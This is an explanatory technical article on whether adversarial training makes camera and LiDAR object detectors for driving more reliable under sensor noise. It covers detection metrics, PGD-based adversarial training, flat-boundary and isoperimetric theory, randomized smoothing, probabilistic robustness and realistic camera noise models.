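# Does reducing adversarial sensitivity make driving perception more reliable under sensor noise?

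## What are adversarial sensitivity and sensor noise?

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to detect other road users. The networks take in camera images or LiDAR scans, which measure distance with laser pulses, and output a list of objects. An attacker can compute a small change to the input that causes a network to make an error. A network's adversarial sensitivity is how easily such changes alter its output. Sensor noise is random error that the sensor itself adds, even when nobody is attacking. Some researchers claim that training a network to resist the computed changes also reduces its errors under sensor noise.

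Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture one label, make errors under attack and errors in noise for a common reason, so a model that is harder to attack should also cope better with noise. If that holds for vehicles, one intervention would serve two purposes that engineers usually treat separately. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by researchers from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, suggested that resistance to attacks may be more a security matter than a safety one, while resistance to ordinary image degradation is highly relevant to safety. The proposed link between the two kinds of resistance is contested. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial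 Training Against Common Corruptions*, found no consensus in the literature on whether adversarial training helps against ordinary degradation. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) excludes attacks from its scope because it considers them fundamentally different from natural degradation.

### One camera frame

Suppose a forward-facing camera captures a frame of a city street with five pedestrians in view. The detector receives the frame as a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255, and computes a large number of candidate boxes from it. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each box as having four numbers that fix its position and size, and a set of class scores that rate how likely it is to hold a pedestrian, a car, a cyclist and so on.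 Some detectors add an objectness score, which rates whether the box holds any object. One-stage detectors such as YOLO compute all this in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies and refines them.

Several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Most detectors therefore keep the highest-scoring box and discard boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. They also discard candidates that score below a confidence threshold, such as 0.5, and report the rest. The scores depend on the pixels, so if a slight change in the image lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.52 to 0.48, the detector no longer reports that pedestrian.

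The list can be wrong in several ways. If no reported box covers a pedestrian at the kerb, that is a missed detection, or false negative. If the detector reports a pedestrian where there is only a signpost, that is a false positive. If it puts a box in the right place but labels the pedestrian a cyclist, that is a misclassification. Evaluators compare boxes only within a class, so a mislabelled pedestrian usually counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection of a cyclist.

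### Turning errors into a score

A reported box seldom fits the real object exactly, so evaluators need a rule for when it is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the reported and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This detection counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.5, but if it is 0.75, the box is a false positive and the pedestrian counts as missed.

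Two ratios follow, which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives in their standard form. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Say the detector computes five pedestrian boxes for the frame, three of them correct, and no box at all for the two remaining pedestrians. Ranked by score, with precision and recall worked out as if the confidence threshold lay just below each row, they look like this:

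| Score | Covers a pedestrian? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | no (signpost) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | no (shadow) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports four boxes, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Average precision summarizes the whole table in one number. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the older Pascal VOC benchmark procedure, which takes eleven recall levels from 0 to 1, finds the best precision available at each level or higher, and averages the results. Here the best precision is 1.00 at the five levels up to 0.4, 0.75 at the next two, and zero at the four levels the detector does not reach. The average precision is therefore 6.5/11, or 0.59. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all object classes. COCO,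 a widely used collection of everyday photographs, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so its scores are lower.

Almost every study of detectors in noise uses mAP, but *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that average precision depends only on the order of the scores and gives no guidance on where to set the threshold. Halving all five scores in the table keeps their order and leaves the average precision at 0.59, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector now reports nobody. Noise that lowers confidence evenly could therefore cause missed detections on the road without changing mAP.

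### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular model err. An attacker can choose which kind of error a detector makes. *TOG* (2020) presents attacks that make the detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, or mislabel them, and demonstrates them on the detectors YOLO and SSD. The attacks work by changing the scores described above. For example, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by lowering the objectness of the candidate boxes around them, or invent one by raising the objectness of boxes over empty road.

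"Small" needs a measure. Write δ for the list of changes, one for every colour value in the image, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. A common choice is an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one value from zero to full brightness gives a smaller l2 norm, 1, but its l-infinity norm is about 32 times the allowed radius. A radius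 therefore means little unless its norm is given, and two studies that seem to disagree about how much adversarial training is best may be using different norms.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its own loss, the number that measures how wrong its output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

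$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

x is an input with correct answer y from the data distribution D, θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within radius ε that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss small on average. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. For a detector, L is typically a weighted sum of losses for class, objectness and box position, so the same formula applies.

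Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each colour value it gives the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move δ a small step α that way. For the l-infinity norm, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For the l2 norm, δ moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.
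4. Project δ back: trim whatever exceeds the radius, and keep every colour value within its valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

With a radius of 8 colour steps and an α of 2, a value of 100 can reach 108 after four rounds, and it stays there while the gradient keeps its sign. The network then trains on the perturbed image with the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a variant that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. According to Kireev and colleagues, training with FGSM takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. They also warn that it can produce a network that withstands the single step but not PGD, though at small radii the single step works as well.

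To check how closely PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but conceded that isolated, more harmful perturbations might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% under the strongest attack they tried. Any such figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because an attack can miss perturbations that cause errors.

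Some other defences only hide the gradient. For instance, a defender can pass each image through a filter with no usable gradient. Step 2 of PGD then returns nothing helpful, but the network still makes the same errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry's form of adversarial training passed their checks. Hiding the gradient gives no reason to expect fewer errors under noise, so results from such defences are weak evidence for or against the claim.

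### Worst case and average case

Noise has no target. To compare it with an attack, Ford and colleagues start from the error set E, meaning all the inputs on which a model is wrong. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of noisy ones, and let d(x, E) be the distance from an image to the nearest error. Then

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = P_{x\sim p}\,[\,d(x,E) > \epsilon\,] \qquad \text{corruption robustness} = P_{x\sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,]$$

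Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure: a single error anywhere within the radius counts as a failure for that image, however rare such errors are. Corruption robustness is an average, and an error counts only as often as random noise lands on it. (Gaussian noise training, the obvious rival to adversarial training, follows the same division: it replaces the maximum in the training formula with an average over random, normally distributed δ.)

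One CIFAR-10 image from the same paper shows how much the two can differ. Under mild Gaussian noise, the network labelled only 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog", so its error rate on this image was close to zero. PGD still found a "frog" error at an l2 distance of 0.159, while the noisy copies lay about 2.22 away. The attack needed a change only about one-fourteenth as large as the noise because PGD searches for a direction that causes an error.

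By definition, neither adversarial sensitivity nor the error rate under noise determines the other. A network could have one tiny region of errors near every image, so that attacks always succeed but noise almost never causes an error. It could also make no errors within the attack radius but fail constantly just outside it, where heavy noise moves the image. If reducing adversarial sensitivity does reduce errors under noise, the reason must be the shape of the regions of inputs that real networks get wrong. Ford and colleagues offer a geometric argument that these regions are shaped so that reducing one kind of error also reduces the other.

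### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers measure the average case with corruption benchmarks, which are standard test sets degraded on purpose. Most follow the model of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built from ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression), each at five levels of severity, and scores a classifier by its error rate relative to that of an older network, AlexNet. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same 15 types to object detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 36.4 on clean data to 12.2 averaged over all corruptions. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026)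 reports that three recent YOLO versions and RT-DETR also degrade steadily as severity rises. Benchmarks made for driving include KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C for 3D detection and *DRIVE-C* (2026) for cameras, and *RESBev* (2026) tests one perception method on both natural corruptions and attacks. How closely the synthetic noise resembles a real sensor's is a separate question. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions at their real-world frequency, but their benchmark score weights all 15 types equally, and only three of them (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise) are noise. A change in the overall score after a new training method, whether better or worse, can therefore hide the opposite change in noise.

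## Why might resistance to attacks reduce errors in noise?

An attacker could choose random noise as a perturbation, so if no perturbation of a given size makes a model err, noise of that size cannot either. This argument is sound, but camera noise is usually too large for it to apply. Ford and colleagues rely on a geometric argument about the shape of the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Their argument can apply to noise far larger than the maximum perturbation used in training, but only if the boundary between correct and wrong answers is nearly flat.

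### Noise inside the radius

Suppose a model is correct on x + δ for an image x and every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Then it is also correct when noise with a norm of at most ε is added to x, whatever the noise's distribution. If 99% of noise samples have a norm of at most ε, the model's error rate on noisy versions of that image is at most 1%.

Now take a colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels and add mild Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 2/255, or two colour steps. The frame has n = 6,220,800 values. The squared l2 length of the noise is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so the length is close to

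$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = \tfrac{2}{255}\times 2{,}494 \approx 19.6$$

and it varies by less than 0.01 from frame to frame. Researchers usually train with l2 radii of a few units at most, so practically every noisy frame lies far outside the region where training gave any protection.

The same noise has a greater length on a larger image: 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image and 3.0 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A network trained at radius 0.5 might do well in noise on CIFAR-10 only because the noise falls within that radius. That explanation would not apply to a vehicle's camera, which produces much larger images.

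The l-infinity norm comes closer to containing the noise. A radius of 8/255 is four standard deviations of this noise. About one value in 16,000 exceeds it, or about 394 per frame, and a single one is enough to put the whole perturbation outside the radius. A radius of 12/255 would contain about 99% of noisy frames. But the argument also holds only if the model is correct everywhere inside the radius. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was correct under attack on only 46% of images, so for the other 54%, containing the noise would not guarantee a correct output.

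### A flat boundary

The geometric argument of Ford and colleagues builds on Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*. Start with a correctly classified image and assume that all errors lie beyond a flat boundary at l2 distance d. Let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. Noise η causes an error exactly when its component along u exceeds d. That component is a weighted sum of independent normal variables whose squared weights add up to 1, so its standard deviation is σ, however many dimensions the image has. The error rate μ is therefore

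$$\mu = P(u\cdot\eta > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative and d comes out positive.)

Ford and colleagues consider a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the clean image. Noise in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance. Almost all of this noise runs parallel to the decision boundary and doesn't affect the classification, while an attacker can direct the whole perturbation straight toward the boundary.

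The formula also works backwards. If adversarial training doubled d to 0.465, the error rate would be Φ(−4.65), or about 1.7 in a million. This is why the claim is attractive: a modest gain in distance would almost eliminate errors in noise. The gain shrinks quickly as the noise gets heavier:

| Noise σ | Error rate with boundary at 0.23 | Error rate with boundary at 0.465 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.00017% |
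| 0.2 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 12% |

On the camera frame at σ = 2/255, a flat boundary only 0.036 away brings the error rate down to 1.7 in a million, whereas containment needs a radius of 19.6. Whether adversarial training could plausibly help a camera in noise therefore depends almost entirely on how flat the boundary is.

This reasoning applies to a single image, but a test set averages over many. If training doubles d for nine images in ten and leaves the tenth at 0.23, the average error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is still far above the 1.7 in a million for an image whose d doubles. If training moves an image to the wrong side of the boundary, the model errs on more than half of its noisy copies. One such image in a hundred would cancel at least half of the gain. This is a real possibility because adversarial training often somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data.

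### Evidence that boundaries are flat

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already distinguished robustness to noise from robustness to attacks for linear and quadratic classifiers. The 2016 paper extended the analysis to any classifier with a smooth, nearly flat boundary. It proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one to change the label. An attacker who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest, which is only about ten times as long when m is 1% of n.

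Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they searched random subspaces for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification. On average, the measured lengths were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted lengths, for subspaces containing from 1% to 100% of the dimensions.

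This is good evidence, but it does not cover pure noise, where m is 1. The theorem's condition on curvature gets stricter as m falls. For one random direction on a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The researchers could not measure the curvature of the full boundary, so they inspected two-dimensional slices. In one network, these looked flat enough to satisfy the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the input's dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √n rule may hold even when the condition is far from met.

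Ford and colleagues tested the formula on noisy images. For each test image, they found the σ at which a network erred on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the flat-boundary formula's line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, because its errors under attack were farther away than its performance in noise implied. Adversarial training increased the distance to those errors more than Gaussian noise training did, but noise training increased the tolerable σ more. The formula would therefore overstate how much a measured increase in d improves performance in noise.

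Even where the formula fits, it may describe only one of several boundaries around an image. In one example, a model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that this boundary is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at the same class found an error at 0.189, and an attack that could aim for any wrong class found one at 0.024.

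The formula also assumes that the noise is independent from value to value, but real sensor noise is neither fully independent nor exactly Gaussian. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) ext. the theory to correlated Gaussian noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along u. The √n factor remains for most directions but disappears in the worst case. For example, if every value in the camera frame shifts by the same random offset, with a standard deviation of 2/255, and u is the direction of uniform brightening, the noise along u has a standard deviation of 19.6, compared with 0.008 for independent noise.

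### The isoperimetric inequality

One part of the theory in Ford and colleagues needs no assumption about the boundary at all. Take Gaussian noise around an image, and let E be any error set that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half. Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

$$\varepsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

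with equality when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The reason is that any set has a surrounding band of points that lie close to it, and among sets of equal probability the half-space has the band with the least probability. Any other shape comes close to more of the noisy copies.

If a model errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.465. This holds for every possible model, so any model that makes errors in noise also has adversarial errors near noisy images. By the same theorem, if at least half of the noisy copies have no error within 0.465, the error rate in noise is at most 1.7 in a million.

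However, the theorem uses distances measured from noisy images, while adversarial training normally perturbs clean ones. In this example, a noisy copy is about 5.5 away from its clean original, so resistance to every perturbation of length 1 around the original does not cover the region around the noisy copy.

Ford and colleagues checked whether the resistance carried over anyway. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. All five of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models came close to the theoretical limit, so the models' errors in noise accounted for most of their sensitivity around noisy images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the median distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. They also tested several defences that only hide the gradient. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so by the inequality these defences cannot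 have raised the limit on how far noisy images lie from errors.

### Curved boundaries and the MNIST exception

Robustness around clean images can be useless in noise. A classifier could be correct within distance 5 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. An attacker would then need a perturbation of length 5, more than twenty times the 0.23 needed in the linear example. But noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of 5.54, give or take 0.07, so the classifier would err on practically every noisy copy. Its boundary is a sphere around the image, so noise of that length crosses it in every direction.

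Ford and colleagues found a milder, real example of such a classifier in the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, and the network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each one. If the threshold is 0.5, changing a black pixel by less than 0.5 has no effect, so the network resists small l-infinity attacks very well. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold, and the network then treats them as white.

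In that noise, the adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained one, so its error rate was seven times as high. Under pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. It did better only under random warping of the image, at 93.2% compared with 89.5%. On clean digits, the two networks differed by less than a percentage point. Street scenes contain many intermediate shades, so a detector could hardly use the same method. Still, the result shows that lower adversarial sensitivity does not always mean fewer errors in noise.

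A rival account of adversarial errors, the off-manifold hypothesis, puts less weight on the boundary's shape. Under this hypothesis, attacks succeed by moving an image away from the kind of data the network has learned from. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on synthetic drawings of curves, which a network had to classify as self-intersecting or not. They controlled the program that made the drawings, so they could restrict an attack to images the program could produce. After training on 66 million drawings, the network was 98.75% accurate. An unrestricted attack at an l2 radius of 0.15 cut its accuracy to 12.86%, while the most effective restricted attack left it at 94.8%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed about 90% of the errors under unrestricted attack.

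This supports the idea that training on noise helps a network resist attacks, but it gives less reason to expect that adversarial training helps with noise. If a network does well only in the regions its training covered, adversarial training may not help with heavy noise, which falls outside the small neighbourhood it covers around each clean image.

### From accuracy in noise to a certified radius

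Randomised smoothing uses the same geometry in reverse: it starts from a classifier's accuracy in noise and derives a radius within which no attack can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, begin with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g's answer cannot change within the l2 radius

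$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With two classes, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For 99% accuracy at σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.23, the same as in the linear example.

The numbers match because a flat boundary is the worst case in the proof. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers with accuracy p_A in the original cloud, the one that loses the most accuracy has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its accuracy after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other such classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds whatever the boundary's curvature.

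On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifiers on noisy images and obtained these results:

| Certified l2 radius | Accuracy on clean data | Correct and certified | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97 on these images, so accuracy in very large noise gives protection against only quite small attacks. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. A plain prediction took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier g then gave no answer on 12% of images. For noise on the road, the more basic limitation is that smoothing doesn't make a classifier work in noise, but needs a base classifier that already does and uses that ability to protect against attacks.

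*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to object detectors. A few extreme values can distort an average of box coordinates, so the extended method takes the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies. An attack within radius ε can move that median only as far as the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs for the unattacked image. With the paper's settings of ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles. If the middle 86% of those outputs place a pedestrian's left edge in nearly the same position, no permitted attack can shift the reported edge by much.

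Smoothing a detector is difficult because it lists its boxes in no fixed order and finds different numbers of them in different noisy copies of an image. Chiang and colleagues grouped the boxes by class and by location, sorted them within each group, and treated the class label as one more coordinate. They ran each noisy copy through a denoising network before detection. On the COCO test images, YOLOv3's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 48.7% to about 32% on clean data, and the guaranteed value under attack was 4.2%. Without the denoiser, these fell to 9.5% and 0.4% because the detector had not been trained on noise. An actual attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by only 1.1%, so the guarantee is probably very pessimistic. Each image needed 2,000 passes through the detector, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

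### Between the worst case and the average

Some researchers apply corruption robustness to a single input, usually with perturbations drawn from within a small radius, and call it probabilistic robustness. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, add a tolerance ρ. An input counts as a failure only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations cause errors:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{P_\delta[\,h(x+\delta)\neq y\,] > \rho\big\}\Big]$$

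Here h is the classifier, and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. At ρ = 0 this is the worst case, excluding errors that random sampling has zero probability of hitting. Larger values of ρ allow a larger share of failures. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, an input must be 0.23 from the boundary for a tolerance of 1%, and 0.465 for a tolerance of 1.7 in a million. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, so ignoring them should avoid most of that loss. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points on a test that required withstanding 99% of the perturbations in an l-infinity ball.

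Measuring very small error probabilities takes a very large number of samples, so *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates them by extrapolation. The method perturbs an image at random many times, records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label each time, and fits a normal distribution to these values. In one example, 10,000 perturbed copies of a CIFAR-10 image gave a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold for a confident error, 0.6, is about 1.7 standard deviations above that mean, so the estimated probability of avoiding such an error is 95.9%. Fewer than 13% of the test images produced normally distributed values, so for the rest Levy and Katz first apply a Box-Cox transformation, which often makes the values normal. The method is intended for aviation-style certification, where the permitted failure probability can be one in a billion per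 hour, but a few hundred or a few thousand samples can't confirm that the fitted curve is accurate at such small probabilities. The estimate also excludes low-confidence errors, which in a detector could still mean a missed pedestrian.

Probabilistic robustness provides a fairly direct test of the claim. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 image classifiers. In most cases, adversarial training also raised probabilistic robustness, often by more than methods designed for that purpose. The purpose-built methods gave less protection against attacks, but they kept more accuracy on clean data and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. The result favours the claim for perturbations within a small radius, as containment would lead one to expect, but it provides little evidence about noise with a length of 19.6.

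*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for such gains. It derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and shows that raising this bound amounts to adversarial training that gives less weight to adversarial examples with higher loss. In the paper's experiments, the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and adding the weights to ordinary PGD training also helped. But the derivation supports worst-case training less than the method's name suggests, because the bound depends only on the average loss over random perturbations. With enough samples, the weights exactly cancel the preference for harmful perturbations, so the method has the same objective as Gaussian noise training but computes it from adversarial samples.

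## Do the standard tests resemble real sensor noise?

Most tests of camera perception under noise add a random number to every colour value in a finished image. In a real camera, noise enters earlier, when the sensor counts photons, and the camera's software alters it before the network receives the image. Real noise therefore varies with brightness and spreads across neighbouring pixels, while most benchmark noise does neither. LiDAR benchmarks simulate a wider range of faults, but researchers have mainly checked whether the simulated weather is realistic.

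### How a camera produces noise

During an exposure, photons release electrons in each pixel, and the sensor measures how many. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same still scene give different counts. If the average count is N, the variance is also N. This is photon noise, or shot noise. The circuits that read out the pixel add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and does not depend on the light. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, write the raw value y of a pixel as gx + b + ε, where x is the number of electrons, g is the gain (recorded units per electron), b is the value recorded in complete darkness and ε is the read noise. With σ_r as the standard deviation of ε, the variance is

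$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = g^2 N + \sigma_r^2 = g\,(\bar{y} - b) + \sigma_r^2$$

where ȳ is the average raw value. This is the Poisson-Gaussian model, in which the variance rises in a straight line with brightness.

Suppose the read noise is 3 electrons and the brightest value in the image corresponds to 20,000 electrons. Suppose also that the camera brightens shadows by raising each value to the power 1/2.2, a common choice, before converting the image to 8 bits.

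| | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons (N) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Photon noise, in electrons | 100 | 3.2 |
| Photon and read noise together | 100 | 4.4 |
| Noise as a share of the signal | 1% | 44% |
| Value in the 8-bit image | 186 | 8 |
| Noise in 8-bit steps | about 0.8 | about 1.6 |

The bright pixel has 23 times as much noise as the dark one in the raw data but only half as much in the finished image, because the brightening stretches the dark values.

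Engineers can measure both terms of the formula. *Supervised Raw Video Denoising with a Benchmark Dataset on Dynamic Scenes* (2020) used photographs of a sheet of white paper on an evenly lit wall, taken at several exposure times, and estimated the read noise from frames that contain no photon noise. Some manufacturers store the two parameters in the camera for each ISO (sensitivity) setting, and *Towards Real-World Video Denosing* (2022) used such values to generate noise.

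The formula leaves out fixed patterns. Pixels differ slightly in their gain and in the signal they record in darkness, and these differences stay in place from frame to frame. Averaging several frames doesn't remove them, and an error they cause may recur for as long as the object stays in the same part of the image. *SNIC* (2025) compared synthetic noise with real noise from several cameras. For iPhone sensors, replacing the Gaussian read noise with frames recorded in darkness brought the synthetic noise closer to the real noise, but for Sony sensors the formula was already very accurate.

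Noise sources vary so much between camera sensors that modelling all of them accurately is impractical, according to *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023). *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) states that denoising methods developed on plain Gaussian noise work relatively poorly on real photographs.

### From raw data to a finished image

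Noise in raw data is nearly independent from pixel to pixel, but processing makes it correlated between neighbouring pixels. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from the pixel's neighbours, a step called demosaicing. If the camera fills in a missing value by averaging two neighbours, the noise in the result has a correlation of 0.71 with the noise in each of them. Denoising averages over larger areas, which makes the noise weaker but blotchier. Compression then discards some of the remaining fine detail.

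Correlated noise in neighbouring pixels can greatly affect a detector. Suppose each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 2 steps, and a decision depends on the average brightness of a patch of 30 by 30 pixels. If the noise is independent between pixels, the average has a standard deviation of 0.07 steps. If the noise comes in blotches of 3 by 3 pixels with identical noise, that rises to 0.2 steps, although each pixel is as noisy as before. In the flat-boundary formula, this triples σ, so an error rate of 1% would rise to 22%. A network that handles independent noise by averaging neighbouring pixels may therefore do much worse with a real camera's noise of the same strength.

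### What the benchmarks add to camera images

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the noisy images in ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so compression follows the noise, as it does in a camera. But they added the noise to finished photographs, so the noise does not go through demosaicing or denoising. The shot noise grows with the brightness of the processed image rather than the original electron count.

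The driving benchmarks do not resemble real sensor noise any more closely. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, built from three widely used driving datasets. Their camera noise is Gaussian, uniform or impulse, with no photon noise. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the same three types. *DRIVE-C* adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions to the geometry and dynamic range of forward-facing automotive cameras. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C remain in use, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

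Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, modelled the physics of sensor noise more closely. Their "ISO noise" combines a fixed amount of photon noise with a varying amount of electronic noise, and their "low-light noise" darkens the image before adding Poisson-Gaussian noise. However, both corruptions still start from ordinary colour images. The researchers also used an index of image similarity to match the strength of each corruption to the visible damage in the older benchmark, so the five levels don't correspond to any camera's settings.

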